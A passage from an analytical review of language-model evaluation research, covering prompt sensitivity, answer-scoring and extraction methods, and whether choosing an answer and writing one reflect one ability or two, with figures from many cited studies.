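This measure detects changes that accuracy misses, including some that may not matter. In tests of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, new templates had by far the largest effect on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 2 7B, the average was 1.12 for new templates, 0.16 for paraphrased questions and 0.08 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight models. Templates probably matter more on multiple-choice questions because they affect how a reply begins. A model that writes "C" under one template and "Option C" under another has chosen the same answer, but each reply may be improbable under the other template, so the measure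 may register a change. A tester who accepts only one of these forms will also treat the same answer as two different ones.

### Marking replies by their meaning

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether the sensitivity would disappear with better scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used GPT-4o to help write twelve prompt templates, which varied the wording, the option labels and the requested answer format.

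Of the six benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond were multiple-choice tests, for which the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options. The other three, NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA, were open-ended. On NarrativeQA, the conventional method counted the words that a reply shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" earned half marks if the reference was "50 years". On MATH, a program checked whether the reply and the reference were mathematically equal. SimpleQA had no conventional method.

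The alternative method used Gemini 2.0 Flash to match answers. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. For the multiple-choice tests, it covers only the four open models, because the conventional method needs token probabilities.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
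| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 (Llama 3.1 and the commercial models) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

(For conventional scoring on NarrativeQA, Hua and colleagues give 0.59 in their table but 0.40 in their text.)

Gemma 2 had the most striking result. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy across the twelve templates ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With answer matching, the standard deviation was 0.005, so the best and worst templates were at most about 2.5 percentage points apart.

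A standard deviation of 0.28 is also very high for scores between 0.25 and 0.90. Scores spread evenly over that range would give about 0.19, so most of the templates must have scored near 0.90 or near 0.25, which is chance level for four options. Probability scoring seems to have worked with some templates and failed completely with others. The same model, Gemma 2, began every MMLU reply with "The" in Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, which made its label scores nearly meaningless. Several of the twelve templates ask for a phrase before the letter, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A program that looks for the letter at the start of the reply would penalize the model for following these instructions.

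Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Two further results support this conclusion. Rankings were already stable on MATH, where the conventional program recognised equivalent answers. The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, for which answer matching raised the average score from 37% to 56% and lowered the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8.

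### Two changes in one comparison

In the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues had the models write a reply under answer matching but not under the conventional method. The improvement could therefore come from the more lenient marking, from letting the models answer in their own way, or from both. To separate the two, a tester would have to mark the same written replies by both methods. The comparisons on NarrativeQA and MATH come closer to this, because the models wrote their answers under both methods. Answer matching made the rankings more stable on NarrativeQA but made almost no difference on MATH.

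Sclar and colleagues' results also suggest that neither probabilities nor written replies are more stable in general. In their tests, the spread was larger for written replies that had to begin with the exact answer than for probabilities, with a median of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. Formats with low accuracy also tended to have few replies that matched any permitted answer, right or wrong. Their prompts included worked examples, which would have led the models to begin with a label. This may be why probabilities did relatively well. Hua and colleagues gave no examples in their multiple-choice prompts. Stability seems to depend on whether the model puts its answer in the place that is scored.

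The rank correlations for all seven models make the results look more stable than they are. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation under answer matching is 0.50 for the four open models but 0.90 for all seven. If the three commercial models always took the top three places in the same order, the average correlation would be 0.82 even if the order of the other four were random. The 0.50 correlation is a better measure of how well a test can separate similar models, and it is not high. But it is based on only four models, and small differences in accuracy can easily reorder them.

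The strongest evidence of remaining sensitivity comes from Hua and colleagues' check on their own scoring. One model answered 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and three students marked the replies. The model was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on 88% of the questions from SimpleQA, 86% from ARC-Challenge, 80% from OpenbookQA, 68% from MATH, 66% from NarrativeQA and 52% from GPQA-Diamond.

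Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on almost half of the GPQA questions. Sampling can't explain this, because the models used greedy decoding. Marking errors probably don't explain it either, since the students agreed closely with one another and with Gemini on this benchmark. The average score can still stay stable, because gains and losses cancel out. Hua and colleagues cite the shares as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2 gets about 90% right, but not for GPQA.

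### Different readings of the same replies

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by applying different extraction methods to the same replies. The study tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. It used four kinds of prompt: one gave only the question and options, one asked the model to reason first, one required a fixed form such as "Answer: C", and one included five worked examples.

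Four people read 1,000 of the replies and recorded which option the model had chosen, if any. The table shows how well each method agreed with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers.

| Method | Question only | Reasoning first | Fixed form | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
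| Label scoring | 0.747 | – | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Agreement among the people | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Search patterns were almost as reliable as a human reader when the prompt fixed the form of the answer or gave examples. They were least reliable when the models reasoned before answering, and label scoring can't be used in that case. Label scoring did worst when the prompt didn't specify the form of the answer.

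A fixed answer format therefore makes extraction easier but leaves the model less room to reason. With xFinder extracting the answers, the models averaged 47.2% on science and mathematics questions when they reasoned first and 43.6% when they had to use the fixed format. On humanities questions, they averaged 55.0% with both prompts. Requiring the fixed format in every subject therefore understates what the models can do in mathematics.

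These results also complicate the claim that poor scoring exaggerates sensitivity, because faulty extraction can evidently hide a real effect of the prompt as well as create a false one. When search patterns extracted the answers, the average over all subjects was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed form, so the choice of prompt seemed not to matter. When xFinder extracted them, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. The patterns had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies, which hid the benefit of reasoning. Asking for reasoning changes more than the wording, so this difference is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

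Using a model to extract answers also causes problems. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. People label such replies as having no valid answer, but the larger xFinder model did so in only 1.9% of cases. It also tended to solve the questions itself. Given ambiguous replies to ARC questions, it still chose an option in up to 68% of cases, and over 80% of those choices were right. An extractor that supplies its own answers would raise the tested model's score and could make different prompts look equally good. Hua and colleagues' check against human markers largely rules this out for their multiple-choice results.

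A simple rule can be enough to extract answers in closed tasks. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, split each option into words and numbers and counted the share that appeared in the reply. The option with the largest share won, and a tie or no match counted as no answer. They compared this rule with four designs of small trained classifier on about 2,000 hand-labelled replies to a psychological questionnaire, ARC and MMLU-Pro. The rule did best overall, and on the questionnaire even the best classifier only equalled it.

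Wang, Ma and colleagues had found the opposite in *My Answer is C*, where a trained classifier was right far more often than string matching. The classifiers in the newer study were trained mostly on replies built from templates, which may have prepared them poorly for real ones. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that strict labelling may also have favoured the rule. Neither method is reliable enough to use without checking a sample of its output by hand.

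### Prompts that do not state the task

Even perfect scoring can't fix a prompt that doesn't make the task clear. Many studies of prompt sensitivity used prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, such as a film review followed only by "Sentiment:". Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared such minimal prompts with prompts that stated the task and listed the permitted labels. They wrote or collected ten of each kind for three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), the topic of news articles (AG News) and MMLU. They tested three Llama models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

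The clearest improvement came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Under label scoring, its average rose from 43.6% with minimal prompts to 57.0% with full instructions. The standard deviation fell from 14.4 points to 0.6, which cut the variance by more than 99%. On film reviews, the average rose from 69.2% to 85.4% and the variance fell by about 65%.

In Pecher and colleagues' study, most of the variation on MMLU came from about three minimal prompts that scored roughly at chance level. They divided the minimal prompts into those that gave the answer letters an above-average probability and those that did not. The first group averaged 52.7% and the second 22.4%. The overall average of 43.6% fits seven prompts in the first group and three in the second. In the second group, each letter had an average probability of only 0.02%, so label scoring was ranking four very improbable tokens,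 much as it seems to have done with Gemma 2.

Instructions sometimes lowered scores. On film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 82.6% to 77.6% with instructions, and its variance rose more than fivefold. Base models also scored lower on news topics with instructions. This may be because base models only continue text and make little use of instructions.

Instruction tuning and worked examples removed much of the remaining variation. With minimal prompts, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 20.7 points on MMLU, which fell to 2.4 when the prompt included two examples per answer category. The examples presumably showed the model what kind of answer to give. Pecher and colleagues point out that part of the benefit of instruction tuning could come from training on these same datasets.

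They also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each layer to predict the right label from the model's internal state. In the middle layers, the probes did well with both kinds of prompt, and their accuracy usually fell in the last layers. This shows that the information needed to choose a label was present. Pecher and colleagues go further and infer that the models could do the task all along and failed only when producing output. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the probes learned the task from labelled examples, whereas a minimal prompt never tells the model what the labels are.

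Variation between minimal prompts may not be prompt sensitivity at all. Rewordings have the same meaning only if each states the task, and a film review followed by one word does not, because it could be a request for a rating, a summary or more of the review. On this reading, the large swings show that models respond differently to different vague requests, as people would.

Mizrahi and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. They added an example of the expected answer format to every BIG-bench Hard prompt, and the rankings on that benchmark agreed much better (W between 0.63 and 0.87) than those on LMENTRY. But the two benchmarks also have different tasks, and Mizrahi and colleagues left the smaller models out of the BIG-bench Hard tests.

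### Sensitivity that remains unexplained

Vague prompts can't explain the changes on LMENTRY, because "Write a word that lacks the letter" and the version with "excludes" are both complete instructions. Scoring may explain some of the difference if one wording led a model to add text that the program marked incorrectly. Mizrahi and colleagues used the benchmark's official marking program and suspected an error in how it marked one of the other tasks. They did not have people mark the replies, so the share due to scoring is unknown.

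Researchers also disagree about which models are less sensitive. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither size nor instruction tuning reliably reduced sensitivity. Both groups found that worked examples reduced it. The two groups measured different things, which may explain the disagreement.

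To measure how combinations of words affect an answer, Qin and colleagues masked the words of a question and its options in every possible combination and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. From this they calculated the effect each group of words has only when all its words are present. In one example, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

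Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects reversed direction or changed in strength by at least a factor of two. This suggests that a stable score can hide instability inside the model. However, the method relies on text with missing words, and a model may react erratically to such fragments even if it is stable on whole questions.

Small internal changes like these would matter most when a model gives two options similar probabilities. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.41 and a wrong one 0.39. Almost any change to the prompt could reverse that order, whereas a lead of 0.90 to 0.05 would remain. This would explain why so many GPQA answers changed and so few ARC answers did. It also predicts that the answers that change will be those with narrow leads. That could be tested, but Hua and colleagues did not report the leads. The explanation fits the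 LMENTRY results less well. Thousands of words lack any given letter, so many answers are correct, and it is unclear why replacing "excludes" with "lacks" should make one Flan-T5 model do worse and a larger one do better.

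## Whether choosing and producing are one ability or two

The three views so far treat the open-closed gap as a fault in measurement. A fourth view holds that choosing an answer and producing one are separate abilities, so both scores can be right. A model would then have no single true score, just as someone who reads French better than they speak it has no single true level of French.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* cites a study of more than 100,000 children in 16 developing countries, which found that children's understanding of language typically developed before their speech and stayed ahead of it. A listener can often work out a sentence from the situation and a few familiar words, but a speaker has to choose and order every word.

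This lead alone does not establish two abilities, because speaking may just demand more of a single ability. Pronouns provide better evidence. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with verbs that suggest who caused an event, such as "admired" in "Tom admired Sarah because". With such verbs, people follow one pattern when they decide whether to use a pronoun and another when they interpret one. Neither pattern is more correct, so extra difficulty can't explain the difference. Some language models showed the same difference. Larger models were more likely to show it, though the wording of the prompt also mattered.

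Pasternak (2026) points out in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* that a language model both interprets the text in its prompt and generates text of its own. It may not use the same knowledge for both tasks.

### What each view predicts

If choosing and producing answers rely on one ability and writing only adds a demand, as Hu and Frank hold, the gap between choosing and producing should shrink as models improve but not reverse. If they are separate abilities, they could improve at different rates, so the gap could also grow or reverse.

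A reversal is weaker evidence for two abilities than it seems, because choosing has its own demands. The model has to read the list, match each letter to its text and reject plausible wrong answers. If this is harder than writing an answer, a reversal will occur even if choosing and producing use a single ability.

Comparing rankings is a stricter test, because if one ability determined both scores, the better of two models would score higher in both formats, apart from chance. The chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever grader marked the replies. The order changed in *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical complaints. On 527 clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% in a question-and-answer format and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 72.9%, but in conversation Opus fell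 to 72.7% and DeepSeek rose to 76.8%. Something besides a single ability must affect these scores, but it could be a habit of advising extra caution in conversation rather than a second kind of medical judgement.

Another test is whether success on a question in one format predicts success on the same question in the other. In *LongAudioSpan*, models' free replies averaged 53.8 out of 100 on questions they had answered correctly with options, and 34.1 on the other questions. A random reply from the first group had about a 65% chance of scoring higher than one from the second, where 50% would mean no connection. The link is weak, but lucky guesses and inconsistent grading would weaken it even if both formats tested the same ability.

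Correlations across models are much stronger. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), models that solve more mathematics and programming problems are also better at spotting errors in reasoning about them. This is poor evidence for a single ability, because general improvements in training would raise both scores even if the two abilities were separate.

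The number of right answers also matters. If a question has only one, a model that can reliably produce it can also choose it, so writing the right answer and then picking a different one is a lapse rather than an inability to choose. If a question has many right answers, a model may be able to produce one without recognising the others. Reversals should therefore be most common on tasks such as writing a summary or continuing a conversation.

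### Models that wrote better than people and chose worse

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported a reversal on these kinds of task in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They argued that models had learned to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, which included dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. In the open version, the model wrote a response and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the closed version, the model picked the reference response from a list. At least one of the models did better than people at writing responses and worse than people at choosing them on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

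The claim compares models with people, and does not say that models score higher at writing than at choosing. West and colleagues state it as

g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

where g is the score for producing, u the score for understanding and ε a fairly large margin. A person who writes as well as the model should choose clearly better. Suppose that a model scores 80% at writing and 85% at choosing, and that a person scores 80% and 95%. The paradox then holds with a margin of 10 points, yet the model's open-closed gap is positive.

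The result also depends heavily on the distractors. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong ones were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. Its ability to write summaries was the same in both cases. Hu and Frank suggest that such adversarial distractors could explain why the models did worse at choosing. A model that writes its own summary doesn't have to rule out subtly wrong ones, and it can leave out any part of the article it has trouble interpreting. Harder distractors don't fully explain the result, though, since people remained accurate with them.

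West and colleagues also asked the models questions about texts the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own writing. Their image experiments are less relevant here because one model made the pictures and others chose among them, so the results can't show how the two abilities relate within a single model.

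More recent work often starts from the opposite pattern, in which models check answers better than they generate them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) studies this pattern for factual knowledge and argues that West and colleagues tested a different kind of task, which may rely on different mechanisms. That argument seems right for dialogue and summaries, where many responses are acceptable.

### Reasoning models and their own wrong answers

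Newer models can often recognise their own failures on a task with many acceptable answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to respond as a particular kind of writer would have between 1831 and 1930, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. Its 866 questions use real passages from the period as reference answers.

Underwood and colleagues took replies that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and showed each one, next to the genuine passage, to the model that had written it. Reasoning models chose the genuine passage in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers contrast this with the findings of West and colleagues, and suggest that imitating the past may be unusually easy to criticise and hard to do, or that reasoning has changed the balance between choosing and producing.

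The test favoured choosing because it used only questions on which the model had already written a poor answer. A second attempt at writing would also have beaten some of those answers by luck. A fairer test would compare the model's choices with new answers it wrote to the same questions.

A reasoning model could also have picked the right passage because it sounded less like a chatbot, without judging whether an Indian historian would have held that opinion. The researchers trained a classifier to tell genuine historical text from machine-written imitations, and none of the models they tested escaped detection completely.

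The difference from the 2023 results may come from the distractors as much as from the models. West and colleagues looked for wrong answers that were hard to reject, while Underwood and colleagues used answers that had already scored badly. To find out whether reasoning changed the balance between choosing and producing, a tester would have to give current models the 2023 tasks with the same hard distractors.

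### Comparing two candidates and judging one

Pasternak found a different kind of reversal when he compared string scoring with direct questions on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word the writer stresses. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. He marked the stress in eight common ways, such as capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

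All the models did better than chance when he compared the probabilities of the two sentences. The smaller ones did much worse when he showed them both sentences and asked which was better, as Hu and Frank would predict. But some larger models did better with this forced choice than with probabilities. Three Gemma 4 models did so by a wide margin, and the largest of them, with 31 billion parameters, reached 95.3%, the best result in the experiment.

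Hu and Frank's account predicts that the direct question will eventually do as well as comparing sentence probabilities, but not that it will do better. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write a word in bold or capitals unless asked, so both sentences are improbable as output and the small difference due to meaning gets lost. In the forced choice, the formatting is part of the prompt, so how likely the model is to write it doesn't matter.

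He tested this by marking the stressed word with random strings of punctuation instead of the usual formatting, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more with string scoring than with the forced choice in nearly every model. Across the 17 models and two forced-choice prompts, the number of cases in which the forced choice was significantly better rose from 5 to 12.

Pasternak suggests that prompts test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production. His experiment supports the simpler conclusion that string scoring has its own task demand when the text looks unusual. Both of his methods are also closed tasks, so the reversal is little evidence about writing an answer.

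Pasternak's results on yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time are a problem for his interpretation. Both formats test comprehension, but scores were generally much lower on these questions than on the forced choice, especially in the larger models, so being able to compare two candidates clearly helps.

The same difference may explain the most striking reversal in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, which tested 14 models as speakers and as judges of what others had said. In one of its three tasks, which was about choosing words such as "the" or "a", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes as speakers but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges. The speakers picked one of two words supplied in the prompt, so their task was closed. The judges saw one finished sentence and had to decide whether it was appropriate. The models did worse when they could not compare two options,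 much as Chandak and colleagues' models did when they judged each option separately.

On the other two tasks, the speakers had to come up with the words themselves. One task used questions with false assumptions, such as "How old is the current king of France?" Judges did better on this task, but their prompt stated the false assumption, whereas speakers had to notice it. On one dataset, Mistral 7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its replies, while its judgements of such replies matched human ones over 30% of the time.

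*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often overlook flaws in a question unless asked about them. In one faulty question, a player holds 561 club cards from a deck, and many models simply do the arithmetic. Without a hint, GPT-4 was the only model to notice more than 30% of such faults, though models recognised many more when asked to look for them. In cases like these, models seem to have the knowledge to spot the fault but don't check for it unless asked.

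The third task in the speaker and judge study was logical deduction. Judges decided whether a conclusion followed, and speakers filled in a missing colour to make the conclusion follow. GPT-5 was perfect in both roles, and GPT-4.1 scored 28 points higher as a speaker than as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% as a judge because its formatting let the scoring program read only about 5% of its verdicts.

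Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether correct judgements went with correct speech on the same items, and concluded that the two are often independent. Their results vary too much to support a general conclusion. On one of the false-assumption datasets, GPT-4o spoke correctly on 97.1% of the items it judged correctly and 3.0% of the rest, which is what a single ability would produce. On the word-choice task, it spoke correctly on 64.4% of the items it judged correctly and 100% of the rest. Independent abilities would give similar percentages for both groups, so this large negative difference suggests another explanation, such as a model preferring "a" when it writes and "the" when it judges.

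### Right answers with faulty reasoning

The widest gaps in favour of producing come from a task in which models grade solutions to mathematics problems. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, damaged the reasoning in correct solutions but kept the right answer. They left out a fact the problem needed, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. They asked nine reasoning models to grade the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws of any kind. A grade below 3 counted as spotting the flaw.

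All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They were much less successful at spotting the flaws, with rates of 25.2% for OpenAI's o1, 51.6% for GPT-5 and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine. When the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong, every model graded at least 90.5% of the solutions correctly.

This task differs from choosing an option in a multiple-choice test. There, a model that can solve the problem can compare its result with the list, so being good at producing answers makes choosing easier. Here, the same strategy leads to the wrong verdict, because the solution's final answer matches even though its argument is bad. To grade the solution properly, the model has to check whether each step is justified.

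The models often used the comparison anyway. Their written reasoning showed that they frequently solved the problem first, found the same answer, and then missed the flaw or made up a justification for it. Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct answer caused these mistakes in four open models. They recorded a model's internal state at the final answer when that answer was off by one, then inserted that state while the model graded the same solution with the right answer. This changed the verdict in 52% to 86% of the cases where the model had originally missed the flaw, which shows that the correctness of the answer was a cause of the mistaken grades.

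In a test with easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly, a gap of about 6 points. They spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when they graded the damaged solutions. But a lower solving score leaves less room for a gap, and the models' problems included harder ones from MATH. Claude Fable 5 had a larger gap than the people but still graded more accurately.

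Some of the flaws are also open to dispute. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", then describes 20 as the number which, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, on the grounds that this amounts to t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues count the grade as a mistake, but the solution does state the relation, though badly. Teachers also differ in how much working they want to see, so whether a missing step counts as a flaw depends on the teacher. People did little better than chance on missing steps, even though the researchers' instructions explained that such solutions were flawed.

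These results are good evidence that a model's ability to solve a problem can differ from its ability to check someone else's argument. They do not show the same for producing an answer and choosing one, because a model can do both well without checking any argument but its own.

### Why the gap shrinks in some studies and grows in others

Hu and Frank found smaller gaps in larger models, while *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* found the widest gaps in the largest models. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

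| | Hu and Frank | *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 base models, up to 70 billion parameters | 27 chat and reasoning models, up to o3 |
| Options in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Reasoning over the options | No | Yes |
| Unit of the gap | Log odds | Percentage points |
| Larger models | Smaller gap on digit matrices, no significant change on reflection problems | Wider gap overall, no correlation with size among reasoning models |

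The most important difference is that only the models in the second study could eliminate options or work backwards from them. More capable models are better at this, so their closed scores can rise faster than their open scores.

This growth must eventually stop, because no score can exceed 100%. Nearly all the reasoning models in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* scored above 90% when they could see the options, so any further improvement had to come mainly in free text, which narrowed the gap. The three reasoning models that gained most from the options had fewer than 14 billion parameters. A gap that first grows and then shrinks would fit these results. Hu and Frank's models could not show the growth because they had no options to exploit.

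In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 11 models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond with and without the four options. Without the options, their average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

| Measure of the gap | Average of the models | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 14 |
| Log odds | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Points beyond what random picking would add | 3 | 8 |

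In percentage points, the gap is about the same at the top as on average. In log odds, the gap at the top is nearly twice the average gap, because a percentage point is a larger change in log odds near 100%. The last row applies Raman and colleagues' formula for exploitation. Guessing at random among four options on the questions missed in free text would raise a score of 51% to 63%, which leaves only 3 of the 15 points to explain. Wen and colleagues also note that drops from different starting scores are not directly comparable, so they divide each drop by the most accuracy that could be lost in that format.

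Random picking can also make small models look closer to large ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a larger and a smaller model from each of six companies on 2,576 medical questions. The larger models led by 10.1 points on average with options and by 13.4 points without them, and the lead was wider without options in all six pairs. If models pick at random among n options when they don't know the answer, any difference in their free-text accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 1/n. With four options, a lead of 13.4 points shrinks to 10.05, almost exactly the measured lead. The smaller models' greater loss when they had to write is consistent with Hu and Frank, but random picking can explain it without any hidden knowledge in those models.

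Even when luck plays little part, a larger model does not always have a smaller gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version, the model judged each word separately. In the other, it wrote out all the words that fit. They scored both versions with F1, which penalises wrong entries and omissions:

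F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries given + entries that belong)

If four words fit and the model lists three words, two of them correct, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.34, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.29 higher when they judged single words than when they wrote the list. In a version with numbers and rules such as "is even", the largest model scored only 0.79 for its lists. It can't have lacked knowledge of the rules, since it judged every number correctly when given one at a time.

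All these models had to write the list straight away. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason first on the word task, its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01, whereas a 24-fold increase in size had not closed the gap in the Qwen models. This would be expected if choosing and producing were a single ability and the task added a demand that size does little to reduce. A gap that persists across model sizes is therefore not enough to show two abilities.

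Reasoning helped less when the models had to write tests for computer programs. Models that could often tell whether a given program was correct wrote tests that rejected most correct programs, usually because they had worked out the wrong expected results. With reasoning, the gap for a Claude Opus model fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1 did not improve. A good set of tests has to accept every correct program, including ones the model has never seen, while judging involves only the program given. These two tasks may well require different skills, but most open questions require only one answer, not a definition of a whole category.

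## Whether the answer is in the model when it can pick it but not write it

A recognition-only item is a question that a model gets right when the answer is among the options and wrong when it has to write the answer. For example, a model might pick "skin" as the largest organ of the body but write "the liver" when it sees no options. The model may have stored the right answer but given another reply a higher probability. It may instead have worked out the answer from the options, through a choice-only shortcut or by ruling out the others, or it may have picked the answer by chance.

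Three tests can help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Rank of the answer's first token without options | Repeated sampling without options | List without the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored but outranked | Near the top | The answer turns up within a few tries | The model may reject the list or still write the answer |
| Supplied by the options | Often far down | The answer rarely turns up | The model does no better than without a list |
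| Lucky pick | Often far down | The answer rarely turns up | The model picks a wrong option just as readily |

Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a model that picks at random among four options is right only 25% of the time on average. A lucky guess is less likely with a longer list, and a random pick from thirty options is right only about 3% of the time. *Fumbling in Babel* (2023), a study of how well ChatGPT identifies languages, comes close to directly comparing guessing with labelling. Its "easy" version lists about ten languages, its "medium" version lists thirty, and its "hard" version gives no list.

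### Before and after pruning

Wen and colleagues tested whether pruning a model erases answers or only lowers their rank. They put 200 questions in each of nine languages to Qwen3-8B, with and without answer options. They then pruned half of the model's parameters and asked the same questions again.

Of the items that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, 12% became recognition-only after pruning in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Random guessing cannot explain the Swahili figure, because another 117% of the items would then have had to fail in both formats, which is impossible. Few items actually failed in both. The English figure may partly reflect answers changing in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The score for written answers in English fell by only 1.1 points, so the pruned model presumably got some questions right that the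 intact model had missed.

The ranks also suggest that many answers were only narrowly outranked. The right first token had a median rank of 3.5 in the whole vocabulary on recognition-only items, compared with 17 on questions that the intact model had already failed. But a high rank for the first token is weak evidence about the whole answer if many other answers start the same way. In the Azores item, the right first token ranked third, but the reference answer was "Around 1427", so that token was presumably "Around", which could introduce almost any date.

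For the sampling test, Wen and colleagues drew ten replies per question and counted a question as recovered if any reply contained the reference answer. Pruning lowered accuracy under greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right reply in ten hardly changed, going from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten samples recovered 30.2% of the questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding. In a comparison over five runs, sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the intact model's.

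Counting any hit among ten replies is generous, because an answer that the model writes only 4% of the time has a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once. The method also uses the reference answer to find the right reply, and the model might not be able to find it without that help. Recovery rates ranged from 59% in Swahili to 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali had many recognition-only items but few recoveries, so near misses probably explain less of its loss.

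Wen and colleagues also changed the list of candidates in the prompt and had the model write its answer:

| Candidates in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three distractors | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated answers | 32.1% |
| The right answer and three distractors | 75.8% |

The paper does not state which version of the model these figures describe, but it was almost certainly the intact one, whose greedy accuracy was also 46.9%. The list helped only when it contained the right answer, so the benefit did not come from showing the model what an answer should look like. Picking at random on the questions the model could not otherwise answer would have raised the score to only 60.2%. But this test cannot establish whether the model already had the answer stored or got it from the list, because showing the right answer would help in both cases.

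A more serious limitation is that every prompt included a passage to answer from, so the model could find the date in the text without having stored anything about the Azores. The distractors were answers to other questions in the same language, so the right option was probably often the only one that appeared in the passage, and a model could have picked it by matching words. Wen and colleagues also tried distractors spelled like the right answer, and the recognition-only rate barely changed (26.5%, against 27.2%). But these distractors also came from other questions, so they would not have prevented word matching.

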